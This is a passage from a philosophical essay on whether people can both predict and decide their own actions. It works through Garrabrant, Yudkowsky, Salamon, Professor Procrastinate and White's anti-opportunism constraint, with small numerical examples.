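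Liu and Price argue in *Heart of DARCness* (2019) that much of the disagreement is about words. They imagine a detective, Marple, who was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it, but has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. She remembers the figure, but it would be misleading to say that she is 75 per cent confident now. The woman in bed may likewise remember that she usually stays there, without relying on that figure while she makes up her mind. Whether she still "has" a probability matters less than whether she relies on it, and she shouldn't rely on it in the way her flatmate does when betting.

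### What one neither knows nor controls

Scott Garrabrant, who wrote with Abram Demski about the five-and-ten problem, has proposed a more general boundary for where Bayesian probability applies. He pictures the world as a network with arrows from causes to effects, with the decision-maker as one point. She can observe facts on paths leading to her and controls facts on paths leading from her. He suggests that Bayesian probability is suited to the remaining facts, which she has not observed and cannot influence.

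His reason is that a standard defence of Bayesian probability assumes this independence. According to this defence, if someone's beliefs break the rules of probability, other beliefs would have predicted better however the world turned out. But this comparison holds the world fixed while the beliefs vary, which is impossible if the beliefs change the world. Garrabrant's example is the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence." The sentence is true if someone gives it a probability of 0.4 and false if she gives it 0.6, so she can't improve her accuracy by moving her probability towards the truth.

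On this proposal, the woman needs no probability for the grey light she can see. She should have one for whether it has snowed outside, since the curtains block her view, and should treat getting up as something to decide. Some facts depend only partly on her, such as whether she has eaten by eight, since her flatmate might bring her toast even if she stays in bed. Garrabrant thinks we may be able to split such facts into a part she controls and a part she doesn't, but he isn't sure how generally this works.

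Getting up may need to be separated into deciding to get up and sticking to that decision. The woman controls what she decides now, but she may not yet control whether she will change her mind when she feels the cold air. If she doesn't, she can reasonably assign a probability to changing her mind, even under Garrabrant's proposal.

### Changing a plan that feels like a prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), describes an unusual way he can get out of bed. He looks at his plan for the next few seconds, replaces an image of staying in bed with one of getting up, and lets the new image produce the movement. The image feels like a prediction, and past experience partly shapes it, but he says that "its actual cognitive role is as a controller". He therefore regards changing it as changing a plan. He doesn't try to convince himself that he is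 more likely to get up than his record suggests.

Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, accepts that people who talk themselves into such a belief may also succeed, because the belief can overwrite the same controlling image. But he objects to believing something because it is useful.

Yudkowsky's account is one person's introspective report, and he says that he rarely uses the method and expects few readers to recognise it. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people explained choices they had never made, are a reason for caution about such reports. Yudkowsky may be able to get up in this way but be wrong about how it works.

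His distinction is still useful. Suppose the woman has tried his method on 20 mornings and got up on 14 of them. Her forecast for the next attempt should be about 0.7. Her plan is still to get up, and because the plan isn't a forecast, it isn't inaccurate on the mornings when it fails. Velleman would call the plan itself a belief. One way to tell whether it works like one is to look at the rest of her planning. If she arranges her day as though certain to be up, the plan is acting as a belief, but if she allows for a 30 per cent chance of failure, she is keeping a separate forecast.

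Yudkowsky thinks that human brains happen to reuse predictive machinery for control, much as the body happens to use superoxide, a highly reactive by-product of metabolism, as a chemical signal. He denies that his experience shows planning and prediction to be the same thing, as active inference might suggest. His counterexample is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 while keeping prediction and planning separate. This shows that a machine can separate the two in chess, but a chess program has an advantage over people because it can assume that it will choose its later moves by the same standards it uses now.

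### Plans too large to consider at once

In a reply to Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon accepts the separation for an agent with a few hypotheses and a few possible actions, but not for one with a very large number of possible plans. Someone writing a blog post can't compare every possible sequence of characters, so she has to make smaller choices that can be combined in different ways, such as whether to include an idea, X, and whether to write for a reader like Alice or one like Bob. To decide whom to write for, she needs to predict whether the post will include X. When she turns to X, that prediction becomes a decision, and she needs to predict whom she will be writing for.

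Some invented scores show how this works.

| | Includes X | Leaves X out |
|---|---|---|
| Written for Alice | 10 | 4 |
| Written for Bob | 3 | 7 |

If she thinks she is more than 30 per cent likely to include X, she should write for Alice, and otherwise for Bob. If she thinks she is more than 40 per cent likely to write for Alice, she should include X. Suppose she first expects to leave X out. She will then write for Bob, and because she is writing for Bob, she will leave X out. Both of her predictions come true, but the post is worth 7 when it could have been worth 10.

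She could avoid this by comparing all four versions. But 30 yes-or-no decisions would give more than a billion versions, so she would have to assume answers to most of them while she considered one. Another reader, replying to Salamon, describes a programmer who is unsure how ambitious a project will be. The programmer needs to predict this to know whether to rebuild the program's foundations first, but his early work will also affect how ambitious he decides to be.

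These examples are a problem for a complete ban on predicting acts that one is still choosing. Levi allows people to assign probabilities to their later choices, but the choices about X and about the reader belong to the same deliberation. A weaker separation is still possible, in which the writer treats whichever question she is considering as a decision and the others as predictions, provided she is willing to switch which is which.

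In an earlier essay, Salamon distinguishes believing that something will happen, which is a prediction one could bet on, from "believing in" something, which she compares to backing a project on a crowdfunding site. Someone who believes in a bakery they are helping to create puts effort into it and acts on the premise that it can succeed, even if they think it has only an even chance of surviving. People who work together can also share a premise that none of them would bet on.

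One of Salamon's readers gives the example of a friend who says he is going to take up exercise. The reader might doubt it and still invite him for a run to support his plan. Similarly, the woman in bed could fill the kettle at night on the premise that she will get up early, while keeping her forecast at 0.7. But if her flatmate asks whether he can rely on her to let a plumber in at six, she should give him the forecast.

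### Planning around one's own failures

Unlike chess programs, people often can't assume that their later choices will meet their present standards. In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has asked to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepts, he will put it off and never write it, which is worse than declining and letting somebody else do it.

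Suppose accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting without writing it is worth nothing. Procrastinate should then accept only if he has more than a 60 per cent chance of writing it. The argument about bets doesn't stop him from using this probability because, as White points out, he is now choosing whether to accept, not whether to write next month.

The philosopher Berislav Marušić objects that someone who predicts what he will do, when he ought to decide it, treats the matter as though it were not up to him. White answers that a person can expect to abandon a resolution and still accept that abandoning it would be his own doing. Hieronymi, in *Decision and Prediction*, similarly distinguishes a future someone is certain of from one he can't affect. In her example, neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain that will make you decide to go for a walk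 at lunchtime. You can be certain you will go, but you still have to decide to go.

Hieronymi thinks that Procrastinate would be irresponsible if he simply resolved harder to write the review. He could instead raise the stakes for himself, for instance by making failure worse, or he could decline to write it. Either response suggests that he can't count on his future self, which she regards as a familiar kind of weakness of will, but neither is an attempt to escape responsibility.

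White gives another case in which settling for second best is responsible. Ideally, you should call your mother on Mother's Day, but you expect to say something cruel on the phone, so you send an email. He contrasts this with a man whose doctor has put him on a strict diet. The man expects to abandon it soon, so he sees no point in refusing the pizza at lunch.

The two people use their predictions differently. Wanting to spare your mother's feelings is a reason to send the email, and also a reason to call her and be kind. The man, by contrast, had already judged the pleasure of the pizza less important than his health. White therefore proposes an "anti-opportunism constraint", under which people may use a predicted failure to justify reducing the harm it will do, but not to justify something they would have to give up if they behaved as they should.

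A prediction can pass this test and still help cause the failure. White's example is Patty, who is trying to quit smoking but keeps a nearly full pack of cigarettes because she thinks she will probably start again and would then save $10. Saving money doesn't conflict with quitting, but having cigarettes in the house makes quitting harder. White is unsure whether this calls for a further rule or whether counting the consequences is enough. If throwing the pack away raises her chance of quitting by one percentage point, it is worth doing as long as quitting is worth more than $1,000 to her. By contrast, storing an expensive ashtray would save money without making her more likely to smoke.

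So it matters how the precaution affects the chance of failure. Putting an alarm clock across the room makes the woman less likely to stay in bed, but cancelling her morning appointments in case she does removes one of her reasons to get up. Declining the review doesn't make failure more likely, but if Procrastinate declines every invitation, he will never find out whether he has become more reliable.

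### Choosing the most productive prediction

*On decision-prediction fixed points* is more optimistic, and advises choosing the most productive belief about oneself when each of several would come true if one held it. It also suggests that someone who could predict herself well enough would not suffer from weakness of will. A reader objected that people can know exactly what they will do and still wish they would do something else. That seems right, since a person who correctly predicts every morning that she will stay in bed has not overcome her reluctance to get up.

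The advice assumes there is more than one accurate belief to choose from. Suppose that Procrastinate's chance of writing the review is f(p) = 0.1 + 0.2p, where p is how likely he thinks he is to write it. His only accurate belief is then 0.125. If he talked himself into a belief of 0.9, his chance would rise from 0.125 to 0.28, but he would accept, which would be worth 2.8 on average, when he should decline, which would be worth 6.

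If he instead has the S-shaped response function described earlier, his stable beliefs are about 0.146 and 0.854. At the higher one, accepting is worth about 8.5, so the advice is good if he can follow it. But if he raises his belief only to 0.45, his actual chance is about 0.44, and his belief will fall back towards 0.146 as he notices this and revises it.

His record may not show which kind of person he is. If he has always been pessimistic, he will have finished about one review in eight with the first response function and one in seven with the second. He could find out more by committing fully to something small, such as a page of comments for a friend, where failure would do little harm.

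Even when the advice works, Procrastinate has to judge which outcome would be best before choosing what to believe. He could use the same judgment to decide to write the review, then base his forecast on how often he has carried out similar decisions. This gives him most of what the advice promises, and if he is unreliable, he will find out from his forecasts.
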